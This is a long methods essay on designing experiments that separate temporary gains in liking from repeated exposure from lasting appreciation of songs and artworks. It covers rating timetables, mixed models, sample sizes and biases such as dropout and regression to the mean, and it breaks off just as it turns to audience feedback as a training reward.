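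Kinkade's glowing landscapes are easy to take in as well as poor in the researchers' judgment, so students may have lost interest because they had nothing left to discover. An easy painting of high quality could lose its appeal for the same reason. Liking for the easy portraits by Leonardo and others did not fall when novices saw them 20 times in a session. This counts slightly against the explanation, but the settings and the pictures were very different. The slight declines in Madison and Schiölde's study fit the explanation better, since they were mostly for simpler music.

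A better experiment would include good and poor works at each level of difficulty, with several artists in every group. If exposure raises ratings only for the good works, easy or demanding, then it helps people recognise quality. If it raises ratings for all the demanding works and lowers them for all the easy ones, then changes in liking mainly reflect how hard the work was to take in. Neither the landscapes nor the portraits allow this comparison.

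### Ease without repetition

Ease can also affect how people rate a work the first time they encounter it. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared poems by well-known poets with poems ChatGPT wrote in their styles. Non-expert readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

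Porter and Machery suggest that readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were more straightforward. A reader can grasp the mood and subject of a simple poem at once, while a poem by T. S. Eliot may take several readings. This fits the initial ratings of the portraits, where novices preferred the easy ones by more than a point. But the AI poems also differed from the others in period, vocabulary and many other ways, and the experiment did not vary ease by itself. Readers did not return to the poems weeks later, so the results don't show whether the human poems would have caught up. AI poems are also not always easy, since newer models can write far less straightforward verse than the one in this experiment.

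Repetition might also make people more likely to mistake an AI-generated work for a human one. Smith found this effect with AI-generated pictures in a first experiment, but not in a larger sample.

The exposure gain misses any lift that comes from a work being easy on first contact, because newcomers' ratings already include it. Suppose readers give an easy poem 7.0 and a demanding one 5.5 on first reading, then give both 7.0 after several readings. The exposure gain is zero for the easy poem and 1.5 for the demanding one, even though readers end up liking them equally. An analyst would underrate the demanding poem by looking only at first ratings and overrate it by looking only at gains, so the later ratings are needed too. The analyst should also compare a demanding poem with others that are about as hard to read.

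## Which experiment separates a temporary boost from lasting appreciation?

To separate a temporary boost from lasting appreciation, an experiment needs to randomly assign who hears which song beforehand and collect ratings both immediately and after a delay. Without random assignment, even a lasting lift in liking can't be attributed to exposure. People who have played a song five times mostly wanted to, so they would probably rate it higher than other people even if the replays had no effect. The delayed ratings are needed because immediate ones could show that four plays added half a point today, but not how much of it will remain next month.

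*The effect of repetition on preference ratings for select unfamiliar musical examples* shows why random assignment matters. The study followed 174 undergraduates in three sections of a music appreciation course, 96 of whom heard a set of pieces repeatedly over five weeks. Ratings rose for those pieces and, by the end, for similar pieces that were new to the students. Liking may have spread from the repeated pieces to their style, or five weeks of a music appreciation course could have made students warm to this kind of music without any repetition. The study had a control group, but students weren't assigned to it at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

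### Assigning songs, plays and dates

In a basic version of the experiment, the listener hears each song either four times or not at all before rating it. The rating takes place on the day of the exposures (day 0), a week later or a month later. This is a *factorial design* because it pairs both levels of exposure with all three delays, giving six combinations, or *cells*. The listener always hears the song while rating it, so a song with four earlier exposures gets a fifth play then.

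Suppose the researcher divides 45-second excerpts from 24 songs into six sets of four. The table shows the timetable for one group of listeners.

| Songs | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | Four plays, then a play with rating | | |
| Set B | Play with rating | | |
| Set C | Four plays | Play with rating | |
| Set D | | Play with rating | |
| Set E | Four plays | | Play with rating |
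| Set F | | | Play with rating |

Day 0 takes about 42 minutes, and each later session takes 6. The researcher mixes the repeated plays of sets A, C and E together so that all three have the same spacing and differ only in delay.

A second group of listeners follows the same timetable with every set moved along one place, so set B replaces set A, set C replaces set B, and so on. With six such groups, every song appears in every cell and nobody rates a song twice. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, call the two-condition version of this arrangement a counterbalanced design. A catchy song can't favour one cell, because it appears equally often in all six, and neither can a generous listener, who rates songs in every cell. Each date also has its own first-contact ratings, which are needed to calculate the exposure gain.

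Half the songs in each set should be comparison works. If four plays add 0.6 points to the songs under test and 0.5 to the comparison works, and both gains remain after a month, only the extra 0.1 counts towards lasting appreciation. The comparison works should be about as hard to take in as the songs under test, and the researcher should choose both before seeing any results.

A larger gain than the average comparison work's is weak evidence that a single song differs from ordinary songs. If ordinary songs' gains have a standard deviation of 0.3, about one in 20 will gain at least 0.5 more than the average. The researcher therefore needs enough comparison works to see how widely their gains vary.

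The design needs two extra groups of listeners. One skips the repeated plays and only rates new songs on each date, to show whether good feeling from the 12 repeated songs spreads to the new ones.

The other group rates the same songs on day 0 and again later, to test whether giving one rating changes the next. These listeners should hear each song three times without rating it, then rate it on the fourth play. By the later date they have already heard each song four times, like everyone else, so a difference in the later ratings must come from the earlier rating and not from an extra play.

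*When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found that judging demanding portraits on many scales raised novices' liking for them, so it is worth checking whether rating itself affects liking. A single question probably has a much smaller effect, because novices who rated each portrait on only four scales and then just looked at it showed no significant change in liking.

### The same listeners or new ones at each date?

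In the timetable above, the same people return on each date but rate different songs. The researcher could instead recruit separate groups for each date, or have people rate the same songs repeatedly.

| Arrangement | What it estimates | Precision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people at each date | Average change in the exposure gain | Lowest, because differences between people add noise | The groups differ by chance or through unequal dropout |
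| Same people, different songs at each date | Average change in the exposure gain | Higher, because each person's general generosity cancels out | Repeated plays of some songs affect ratings of others |
| Same people, same songs | Average change, and how each person's liking for a song changes | Highest for exposed songs, with no extra benefit for first contact | The first rating affects the second |

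Having each listener rate the same song twice improves precision because subtracting one rating from the other removes influences that both ratings share, such as a love of jazz. If the ratings have standard deviation σ and a listener's two ratings of a song have a correlation of 0.7, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − 0.7) = 0.6σ², compared with 2σ² for ratings from two unrelated people.

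However, having the same person rate a song twice helps only with the exposed songs. Someone who rates a new song on day 0 is no longer new to it a week later, so each first-contact rating still has to come from someone who hasn't heard the song. With n ratings in each cell and a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two ratings of an exposed song, the variance of the estimated change in exposure gain falls from 4σ²/n to 2.6σ²/n, so the experiment needs about a third fewer ratings for the same precision.

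The main danger is that listeners will remember their first answer and repeat it, hiding a real change in liking. Research on political surveys suggests that repeating questions has a small effect. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reports six studies in which repeated questions made estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* later varied the design of six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults. Treatment effects were consistently weaker when people answered repeatedly, although the average reduction was small. None of these studies concerned liking for music, so the group that rates songs twice is still worth including.

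Following the same person and song also shows how each listener's rating changed, which the other arrangements can't. If the average gain is 0.5 on day 0 and 0.5 a month later, every listener may have kept the half point, or half of them may have lost it while the other half gained another half point. Separate groups would produce the same averages in both cases. Even with individual records, the researcher would have to allow for people not rating a song exactly the same way twice.

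Any experiment with later sessions depends on participants coming back. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the usual claim of greater precision assumes the choice of design doesn't reduce the number of participants.

### A model for the ratings

A *mixed model* estimates the average effects of exposure and delay while allowing people and songs to differ. Let X be 1 for a song with four earlier exposures and 0 for a new song. Let D7 be 1 for a rating after a week and D30 be 1 for a rating after a month, with both 0 on day 0. A rating y is then

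y = b0 + b1X + b2D7 + b3D30 + b4(X × D7) + b5(X × D30) + person terms + song terms + e.

The table explains the first six terms. Its example uses the first invented song's exposure gains (0.30 on day 0, 0.57 after a week and 0.19 after a month), with first-contact ratings of 6.8, 6.5 and 6.6.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Mean first-contact rating on day 0 | 6.80 |
| b1 | Exposure gain on day 0 | 0.30 |
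| b2 | Change in first-contact ratings after a week | −0.30 |
| b3 | Change in first-contact ratings after a month | −0.20 |
| b4 | Change in exposure gain after a week | +0.27 |
| b5 | Change in exposure gain after a month | −0.11 |

Together, b4 and b5 make up the *exposure-by-delay interaction*, which measures how the gain changes over time. In the example, the mean rating of exposed songs falls only from 7.10 to 7.07 in the first week, but b4 shows that the gain nearly doubles.

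The person terms allow for some listeners rating everything highly, some gaining more from repetition, and some losing that gain sooner. The song terms allow for the same kinds of difference between songs. The remaining term, e, includes a listener's particular taste for one song and ordinary inconsistency. An analyst can't separate the two when each listener rates each song only once.

Analysts often leave out the song terms by averaging each person's ratings over all the songs. Judd and colleagues warn that this produces too many false positives when researchers want to generalize to other songs. If three of the 24 songs happen to grow on people, the average may rise consistently across listeners, but another 24 songs might show no rise.

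The false positive rate also depends on which differences between people the model includes. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments in which one factor varied between people and the other within each person. A study has this design if a separate group is tested at each date and everyone rates both exposed and new songs. The model then needs a *random slope* for exposure, a term that lets the exposure gain differ from person to person. In simulations with 24 people, leaving out this slope produced false positives 17% of the time with four ratings per person in each condition and 40% of the time with 16, instead of the intended 5%.

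When the same people return on every date, as in the timetable, exposure and delay both vary within each person. Barr's rule then requires a slope for the interaction, so that people can differ in how their gain changes over time. Songs need the same kind of slope because every song appears in every combination of exposure and delay. In another of Barr's simulations, a model that included the simpler slopes but omitted the interaction slope did worse than a model with no slopes.

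To include the comparison songs, the analyst adds a variable that marks the songs under test and lets all six b terms differ between the two groups. Appreciation counts as lasting if the gain after a month is larger for the songs under test than for the comparison songs.

The song terms also provide an estimate of each song's own gain, which the model pulls towards the average to allow for luck. Suppose that true gains vary between songs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that chance error in one song's measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.26. For a song that measures 0.8 above average, the model would estimate

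0.8 × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.46.

This kind of adjustment would have reduced the apparent gains of the 20 abstract paintings Smith picked out, whose advantage disappeared with new viewers.

### What each pattern would mean

The table lists the main patterns that the three dates could show. The gains are invented.

| Pattern | Day 0, day 7, day 30 | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fades | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Ease of processing wears off, or other music makes the song stand out less |
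| Holds | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | The gain is lasting, or recovery from satiation hides a fading lift |
| Grows | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 | Satiation wears off, listeners forget why the song feels easy, or they rehearse it mentally and come to appreciate it |
| Grows, then fades | 0.30, 0.57, 0.19 | Satiation wears off first and a temporary lift follows |
| Dips, then recovers | 0.70, 0.21, 0.43 | A temporary lift wears off before satiation does, or listeners hear the song elsewhere after the first week |

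The dip is the least intuitive of these patterns, but it needs only a small change to the earlier formula. Suppose that the temporary lift now fades faster than the satiation:

E(t) = 0.8e^(−t/3) − 0.6e^(−t/14) + 0.5.

After a week, the lift has almost gone but more than half of the satiation remains, so the measured gain is only 0.21. By day 30 it is back up to 0.43. A researcher who stopped after a week would conclude that most of the gain was temporary, even though the song's lasting gain is 0.5. Satiation can last longer than a week, as it did with the favourite choruses.

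No pattern of immediate and delayed ratings establishes lasting appreciation without comparison works, and a fading gain doesn't rule it out. Suppose the ratings gain for the songs under test falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over a month, while the gain for the comparison works falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The immediate ratings were inflated by about 0.4, but after a month the gain for the songs under test is still 0.4 larger than the gain for the comparison works.

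Showing that a gain has held also takes more than a test that finds no significant change. With 200 independent ratings per cell and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gain is about ±0.42. If the gain was 0.4 on day 0 and the estimated change is zero, the data are compatible with a gain that has disappeared or doubled. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and conclude that the gain has held only if the whole interval falls within that limit.

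### How many ratings does the experiment need?

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a 0.2-point change in the exposure gain between day 0 and day 30, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. That spread is realistic, since quality ratings for recordings of a piano piece had standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.7 on a 1-to-9 scale in *Why live recording sounds better* (Shoda and Adachi, 2015).

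The change in gain depends on four cell means, for exposed and new songs on both dates. With n independent ratings in each cell, each mean has a variance of 1.5²/n. The four variances add up, so the standard error of the change is

√(4 × 1.5²/n) = 3/√n.

For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided 5% test, the true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of that 2.8, 1.96 comes from the significance test and 0.84 from the required power. Solving 0.2 = 2.8 × 3/√n gives n = 1,764 independent ratings per cell. The four cells therefore need about 7,060 ratings, and all six need about 10,600.

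Showing that exposure has any effect takes far fewer ratings than showing that the two gains differ. The average of the two gains has a quarter of the variance of their difference. Leon and Heo build this general relationship into their formula in *Sample sizes required to detect interactions between two binary fixed-effects*. Detecting an average gain of 0.2 would therefore take 441 ratings per cell.

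A change in an effect is also often smaller than the effect itself. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives its figure by assuming the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Here, estimating a change of 0.1 would take 7,056 ratings per cell (16 times 441).

The blog Data Colada also warns that it takes many more people to detect that an effect has shrunk than to detect the effect itself. If 100 people split between two groups are enough to detect an effect, an experiment with four groups needs 800 people to detect, with the same power, that a new condition reduces the effect by 70%. Most published experiments on delay are far smaller, so their null results are only weak evidence that delay changes nothing.

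Including comparison works increases the number of ratings needed. Detecting that the gain after a month is 0.2 higher for the songs under test than for the comparison songs again means comparing two differences, so it takes about 1,760 ratings in each of four cells. Detecting a change of 0.2 in that advantage between day 0 and day 30 would take about 3,530 ratings in each of eight cells, or about 28,000 in all.

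### Several ratings from each person

The figure of 1,760 assumes independent ratings. Several ratings from one person in the same cell provide less information than the same number from different people, because a generous listener rates every song higher. This is known as *clustering*. If the correlation between a person's ratings of different songs is 0.15 and each person gives eight ratings in one cell, the required number of ratings increases by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.15 = 2.05. Each cell then needs about 3,620 ratings from about 450 people.

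When each person rates works in every condition, differences in how generously people rate cancel out. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, 60 people gave an average of 3.4 to artworks they had seen in an earlier session and 3.2 to new ones. The difference was highly significant (F = 22.4) because each person rated both kinds of work. If separate groups had rated the seen and the new works, with similar variation between people, detecting a difference of 0.2 with 80% power would have required about 280 people in each group.

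The number of ratings the rotation saves depends on where the variation in ratings comes from. Judd and colleagues cite a study by Hönekopp in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. About 15% of the variance came from differences between raters, 26% from differences between faces, 33% from individual tastes for particular faces, and 26% from error. If song ratings divide up the same way, the rotation removes the first two parts and leaves 59%, so the requirement falls from 1,764 ratings per cell to about 1,040. That would take 260 people giving four ratings each per cell. The saving would be smaller if tastes in music are more individual than tastes in faces, which they may be.

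This calculation still assumes that the gain changes equally for every person and every song. If it doesn't, the variance of the estimated change is approximately

(1.33 + p²)/N + s²/S,

where N is the number of listeners and S the number of songs. The 1.33 is the remaining 59% of the rating variance, p is the standard deviation of the true change in gain between people, and s is the standard deviation between songs. To detect a change of 0.2, the total must be no more than (0.2/2.8)² = 0.0051.

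The table gives the approximate number of listeners needed if p is 0.5 and each listener hears 24 songs, regardless of how many songs the whole experiment uses.

| Songs in the experiment | If s = 0 | If s = 0.3 | If s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 310 | 1,170 | No number is enough |
| 48 | 310 | 490 | 890 |
| 96 | 310 | 380 | 460 |

With 24 songs and s = 0.4, the songs alone contribute 0.4²/24 = 0.0067, which is over the limit. With a million listeners, the researcher could measure the change for those 24 songs very accurately but still wouldn't know whether it was typical of other songs.

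Judd and colleagues say that many researchers miss this and recruit more participants when they need more works. In the lie-detection research they mention, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge. They also show that a study has more statistical power when each participant responds to a different set of works than when everyone responds to the same ones. This requires enough works, which a streaming catalogue could easily supply.

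Published effect sizes can make these calculations go wrong. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) analysed an experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words. The effect was 0.087 standard deviations when measured against the spread of individual responses, but 0.87 when they first averaged each person's responses. The difference was 16 milliseconds in both cases, but averaging had removed most of the noise. A researcher who enters an effect size from averaged ratings into a formula for single ratings would recruit far too few people. In the example here, a change of 0.2 is only 0.13 standard deviations of a single rating.

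Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. That figure is for a simple difference between two conditions, so its closeness to 1,760 is a coincidence. Their method is more useful here than the figure. They simulated many experiments of a given size and counted how often the analysis found the effect, which showed that a standard formula had been too optimistic for their data. A researcher could simulate the whole six-cell experiment the same way, including people who don't return.

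### How long should the delay be?

A one-month delay is convenient but may be too short for a temporary lift to disappear. If the lift halves every ten days, about an eighth of it remains after a month and less than 1% after ten weeks. If it halves every month, about a fifth remains even after ten weeks. Nobody has measured the rate for songs well enough to tell which is closer.

Shoda and Adachi waited ten weeks after a set of piano concerts before asking the audiences to rate recordings, so that exposure effects would pass. They judged this long enough because work by Peretz and colleagues had indicated that a mere exposure effect can disappear in a month. To test whether pianists play better in front of an audience, they had 13 pianists record Schumann's *Träumerei* both at a small concert and alone. The 153 audience members later rated both recordings by the pianist they had heard. On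 average, they gave the concert recordings 6.77 out of 9 for quality and the recordings made alone 6.47.

The wait was a sensible precaution, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it worked. Every listener had been at a concert, so there were no ratings from first-time listeners for comparison. They had already heard the performance on the concert recording, while the other recording was new to them. Any remaining exposure effect would therefore have favoured the concert recording, which they preferred.

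Hearing a piece that everyone already knew one more time probably had little effect on ratings ten weeks later, especially when both recordings were by the same pianist. But the most musically trained listeners were the only group clearly more moved by the concert recording, and they may also have been the most likely to remember the performance. Ratings from people who had attended none of the concerts would help test whether the earlier hearing mattered. If they preferred the concert recordings by a similar amount, the earlier hearing would be unlikely to explain the preference.

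A delay that is long enough for one kind of exposure may be too short for another. The melodies in Peretz and colleagues' experiments had little exposure, whereas a song played every day for a month may leave a more lasting boost or satiation. Researchers should therefore test the delay with the same kind of work and exposure schedule that the ratings are meant to assess.

When to collect the delayed ratings also depends on their purpose. Someone choosing songs for a summer playlist may only need to know whether people will still like them in six weeks. Someone looking for songs that people will value for years needs to collect ratings much later, and even ten weeks would be a compromise.

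Ratings on three dates are enough to distinguish the two invented songs that looked alike on day 0 and day 7, but not to identify every possible curve. A formula with a temporary lift, satiation and a lasting gain has five unknowns: the size and speed of the lift, the size and speed of the satiation, and the size of the lasting gain. Many combinations of these five numbers would fit three measured gains perfectly.

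The researcher could give each listener randomly chosen return dates between day 1 and day 70, instead of bringing everyone back on day 7 or day 30. Some sessions would fall while satiation was still wearing off, and others after most of any temporary boost had probably gone. The researcher could then fit a curve to the gains over the whole period, but would have fewer ratings for each part of it. Every session would still need both exposed and new songs.

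## What else can make a delayed rating differ from an immediate one?

Ratings can rise or fall between two dates even if the lift from exposure and any satiation stay the same. Listeners drop out, forget songs, hear them elsewhere or use the rating scale differently on another day. Some of these changes are easy to mistake for fading inflation, and others for lasting appreciation.

### Choosing works for their high ratings

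Suppose a researcher has one immediate rating for each of several hundred songs, on a scale from 1 to 7, and follows up only the songs that scored 6. Across all the songs, the mean is 4 and the spread is the same on both dates, and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.6. The expected second rating of the chosen songs is

4 + 0.6 × (6 − 4) = 5.2.

The chosen songs lose 0.8 points although nothing about them has changed. This is *regression to the mean*. A score of 6 is partly luck, such as a rater being in a generous mood, and the researcher has picked songs whose first ratings were raised by luck. On average, luck will neither raise nor lower their second ratings.

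Under the simple test, the drop would count as inflation. Songs that scored 2 have an expected second rating of 2.8, a rise that could be mistaken for growing appreciation. If the highest-rated songs fall and the lowest-rated songs rise while the overall mean and spread stay the same, regression to the mean is the likely cause. It may explain some of the changes in Manolovitz and Ogihara's study, where some songs rose from "don't like" and others fell from "like".

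A researcher can avoid the problem by following up every song or a random sample. To study only the top songs, the researcher can choose them with one set of ratings and use a second set, collected the same day, as the baseline, which would then already be about 5.2. Averaging several listeners' ratings also helps. If two listeners' ratings correlate at 0.6, averages of four listeners' ratings correlate at 0.86, and songs that averaged 6 would average about 5.7 the next time.

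### Listeners who don't come back

People who liked a song have more reason to return for a session in which they will hear it again. Suppose half of the listeners rate a song 8 and the other half rate it 4, for a mean of 6. If 90% of the first half and 50% of the second half return, and they all give the same rating as before, the delayed mean is 6.6.

To check for this, the researcher can compare the immediate ratings of people who returned with those of people who didn't. Calculating both means from only the people who returned would remove the false rise, since both would then be 6.6. But that result describes only those people. If the others stayed away because they had come to like the song less, the researcher would miss the change the experiment was meant to detect.

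Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of dropout, because it makes the groups comparable only at the start. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) lists equal dropout among the assumptions of an ordinary comparison between randomly assigned groups. Listeners who have sat through many repeats may be less willing to return than listeners who haven't.

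Statistical analysis can do little about heavy dropout. If 20% of ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 are missing and the researcher assumes nothing about them, the true mean could lie anywhere in a 1.8-point range, which is nine times the 0.2-point change in the earlier sample-size example. It is better to reduce dropout by keeping the later session short and paying people mainly for completing it.

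### Rating from memory

A researcher could save time on the delayed rating by sending listeners a list of song titles and asking how much they like each one. The listeners would then be rating what they remember instead of what they hear, so the task would change as well as the date.

Listeners are also more likely to remember the songs they liked. In *Listeners Remember Music They Like* (Stalinski and Schellenberg, 2013), students rated how much they liked 24 unfamiliar 15-second excerpts, from 1 to 7. They later heard these excerpts mixed with 24 new ones and rated each from 1 (certain it was new) to 10 (certain it was old). The table shows the recognition ratings of the old excerpts for 47 students tested after about ten minutes and 46 others tested the next day. New excerpts averaged about 3.

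| Rating at first hearing | Recognition after 10 minutes | Recognition after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Liked (6 or 7) | 8.16 | 8.11 |
| Neither (3 to 5) | 7.30 | 7.49 |
| Disliked (1 or 2) | 7.31 | 7.13 |

The memory advantage for liked excerpts was about as large after a day as after ten minutes. In a later experiment, students were not significantly more likely to say they recognised new excerpts if they liked them, so they weren't just saying yes to any music they enjoyed. The advantage remained when Stalinski and Schellenberg allowed for how familiar each style was. However, they did not control which excerpts people liked, so closer attention to certain excerpts could have increased both liking and memory.

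If listeners skip the songs they have forgotten, the delayed average goes up. Suppose they remember 80% of the songs they rated 8 and 60% of an equal number they rated 5. The remembered songs average 6.7, compared with 6.5 for all the songs. The bias may be smaller when people work from titles, since Manolovitz and Ogihara found no significant link between listeners' first rating of a song and whether they later forgot it. Many blank answers would be a warning sign of this bias.

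Even when people remember a song, they may rate it differently from memory than on a replay. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had 32 people rate their feelings continuously during pleasant and unpleasant film clips, then evaluate each clip as a whole. The overall evaluations depended mostly on a clip's most intense moment and its ending, and little on its length. A song with a thrilling last chorus might therefore get a higher rating from memory than on a replay, and one with a weak ending might get a lower rating. Playing the song again for every rating prevents both problems.

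### Effects of giving the first rating

Listeners may repeat their first rating to be consistent, which hides any rise or fall in their liking. An unusually large share of identical ratings would suggest this.

People forget many of their answers over a few months. In a German online panel described in the University of Mannheim's *New Publication in Survey Research Methods*, some people still remembered their answers after four months, but far fewer than in earlier studies that repeated questions within one survey. Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022), in *Memory Effects*, found that people who had given extreme answers recalled them better. If this applies to music, listeners' wish to be consistent would hide the most change in ratings of songs they first loved or hated, including the highly rated songs a researcher is most likely to follow up.

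Jordan and colleagues tested how much repeating a question within one sitting changes the measured effect. The effect was smaller in 16 of their 18 comparisons when people answered the same or a similar question twice. The median reduction was about 20%, but none exceeded 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repetition would probably matter even less with weeks between the ratings. Having each listener rate a song only once, as in the rotating timetable, avoids the problem.

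Asking people about something may also change what they do afterwards (the *mere-measurement effect*). For example, students who had answered questions about their intention to exercise were more likely than other students to report exercising two months later (26% compared with 14%). *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after correcting for unpublished results. It found little support for any of the main explanations of the effect, so it is hard to predict whether the effect would extend to rating songs.

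Newer studies give weaker support for the effect. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, estimated it at only 0.06 across 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people. The estimate was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. Selective publication or flexible analysis probably explains part of that difference, although the six trials also had quite varied results and concerned different kinds of behaviour.

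A more recent review by Long, Huberts and colleagues (2025), *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, is more favourable. They found that answering health questionnaires made the measured outcomes 1.17 times as likely. But their review covered only nine articles, with widely varying results, and left out a preregistered screening trial of 39,538 people that Miles and colleagues included. The two reviews also share at least one trial, so they aren't fully independent.

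For creative work, the effect matters more for return rates than for ratings. Suppose 30% of listeners would go back to a song without being asked about it. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.06 would raise this to about 32%, and an effect of 0.24 to about 40%. The extra plays could then influence a delayed rating. A researcher can check for this by leaving some randomly chosen listeners unasked until the end. Otherwise, the analysis assumes that measuring people doesn't affect later measurements, an assumption that *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (2021) identifies as standard in trials.

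### Hearing the song between ratings

Listeners may still hear the song by chance during the three weeks without planned plays. A popular song may come on in shops, in videos and at friends' houses, while an obscure one probably won't. These unplanned plays usually raise the delayed rating, since even the half-attentive listeners in Szpunar and colleagues' experiment liked music more the more often they heard it. But if the song is played everywhere, listeners could tire of it and rate it lower.

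Unplanned plays can both raise the rating and shrink the exposure gain. Suppose n earlier plays add 0.3 × log₂(1 + n) points to a rating, in line with the logarithmic pattern Zajonc found, and this effect doesn't fade. The table shows what happens if everyone hears the song three times by chance during the interval.

| Time of rating | Lift after four planned plays | Lift with no planned plays | Exposure gain |
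|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| After three chance plays | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The exposed listeners like the song more than before, yet the gain has dropped by more than half because the "new" listeners are no longer new to it. Excluding everyone in the comparison group who has heard the song creates a different error. The gain would be 0.90, because it would still include the effect of the exposed listeners' chance plays. People who haven't heard a popular song may also have unusual tastes.

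Using unreleased songs mostly prevents participants from hearing the music elsewhere, and newly generated songs are easy to obtain. With released songs, the researcher can check listening histories and ask about plays elsewhere, although people won't remember everything they heard in shops. If the gain changes most for songs with many public plays, hearing them outside the study is a likely cause.

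Listeners can also replay a song in their heads. *The persistence of musical memories* describes research by Beaman and Williams in which most respondents said a tune could stay stuck in their head for hours or longer, though the research did not measure how long this usually lasted. Researchers cannot prevent these replays, and they may not want to remove them. If a song stays in people's minds because it is catchy, the replays are partly an effect of the song itself.

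### A different setting

The gain in liking from exposure may depend on meeting the work again in similar circumstances. De Zilva and colleagues tested this in five experiments. They repeatedly showed people faces and shapes, each paired with a nonsense word as a cue, and then asked how pleasant the faces and shapes were. People preferred the familiar ones to new ones when the original pairs stayed together. Rearranging the pairs or introducing a new cue disrupted this preference.

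Rearranging the pairs is the more informative change, because everything on the screen was still familiar and only the combination was new. The loss of the preference therefore can't be due simply to an unfamiliar word putting people off. Showing the word before the picture instead of with it made no reliable difference.

A nonsense word beside a face is a very limited setting, and Peretz and colleagues found that changing a melody's timbre had little effect on the liking it had gained. But a delayed session usually changes much more than a word. The Saturday listener may play the song five times on good headphones at home, then rate it three weeks later on a phone in a noisy train. Even in a laboratory, the room, the time of day, the experimenter and the other songs in the session may all differ. If the gain in liking depends on any of these, it will seem to fade with time.

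A researcher can separate the effects of time and setting by testing half of the listeners in a new setting on each date. If the gain in liking is 0.5 in the original setting and 0.1 in the new one, both on day 0 and a month later, the loss is due entirely to the change of setting. Keeping the setting constant also avoids the problem, but the result may apply only to that setting. A researcher who wants to know whether people will enjoy a song in everyday life should also vary the setting during the original plays.

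### Mood and use of the scale

Mood can change which songs people prefer as well as how generously they rate them. Stalinski and Schellenberg cite experiments in which tiredness or a sad mood removed listeners' usual preference for happy-sounding over sad-sounding music. If the immediate ratings come at the end of a long session and the delayed ratings come in a short one, ratings of sad songs could fall relative to those of happy songs because the listeners are less tired. Each set of songs should therefore contain a similar mix of happy and sad ones, and listeners should take a break before the immediate ratings.

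Ratings can drift even within a session. In the first of de Zilva and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings in the first half of the test than in the second, though the difference was not reliable in the other four. Playing the songs in random order stops such drift from favouring particular works.

Between sessions, people may shift all their ratings up or down, or start using more or less of the scale. If they bring every rating 20% closer to the middle, an exposure gain of 0.5 becomes 0.4 even though nobody's liking has changed. Ratings across songs will also be less spread out, so dividing each gain by the spread of newcomers' ratings on the same date would correct for this compression.

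### What a first-contact group removes

Comparing exposed listeners with first-time listeners on the same date cancels out a shift that affects both groups equally, but not an influence that affects the exposed listeners more.

Regression to the mean can make the effect of exposure seem to fade when it hasn't. Suppose earlier plays add a constant 0.5 points to every song's rating, and songs are chosen because exposed listeners rated them 6. If newcomers respond to the same qualities in the songs, they will rate the chosen ones about 4.7 on either date. The exposed listeners' ratings will fall from 6 to 5.2, because chance had raised the first ratings of the chosen songs. The gain from exposure will therefore seem to fall from 1.3 to 0.5.

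Dropout can have the opposite effect. Suppose repetition raises ratings by one point for half of the listeners and lowers them by half a point for the rest, who have tired of the songs. The average gain is 0.25. If 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second return, the average gain among those who return is 0.40. Having them rate new songs in the same session doesn't correct this.

| Cause | Usual effect on the delayed rating | Does a first-contact group remove it? |
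|---|---|---|
| Choosing high-scoring works | Lowers it | No, if the choice used the exposed listeners' immediate ratings |
| Dropout | Raises it | Only in part, and only if the returning listeners also rate new songs |
| Rating from memory | Raises the average if people forget works they didn't like | No, because newcomers have nothing to remember |
| Repeating the first answer | Keeps it near the immediate rating | No, because newcomers have no earlier answer |
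| Mere measurement | Little or none; may prompt extra plays | No, if only the exposed listeners answered earlier questions |
| Contact during the interval | Raises it, or lowers it after too many plays | No, and contact among newcomers can shrink the gain |
| Change of setting | Lowers it | No, because newcomers have no earlier setting to match |
| Mood | Either direction | Yes, if it affects ratings of familiar and new works equally |
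| Different use of the scale | Either direction | Yes for a uniform shift, no for a change in spread |

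## What should a reward based on audience feedback measure?

A feedback signal that is good enough for research may still be too weak for training. A researcher who mistakes a temporary rise in liking for appreciation draws one wrong conclusion, but thousands of training steps will reinforce the same mistake.

### Three ways to raise immediate ratings

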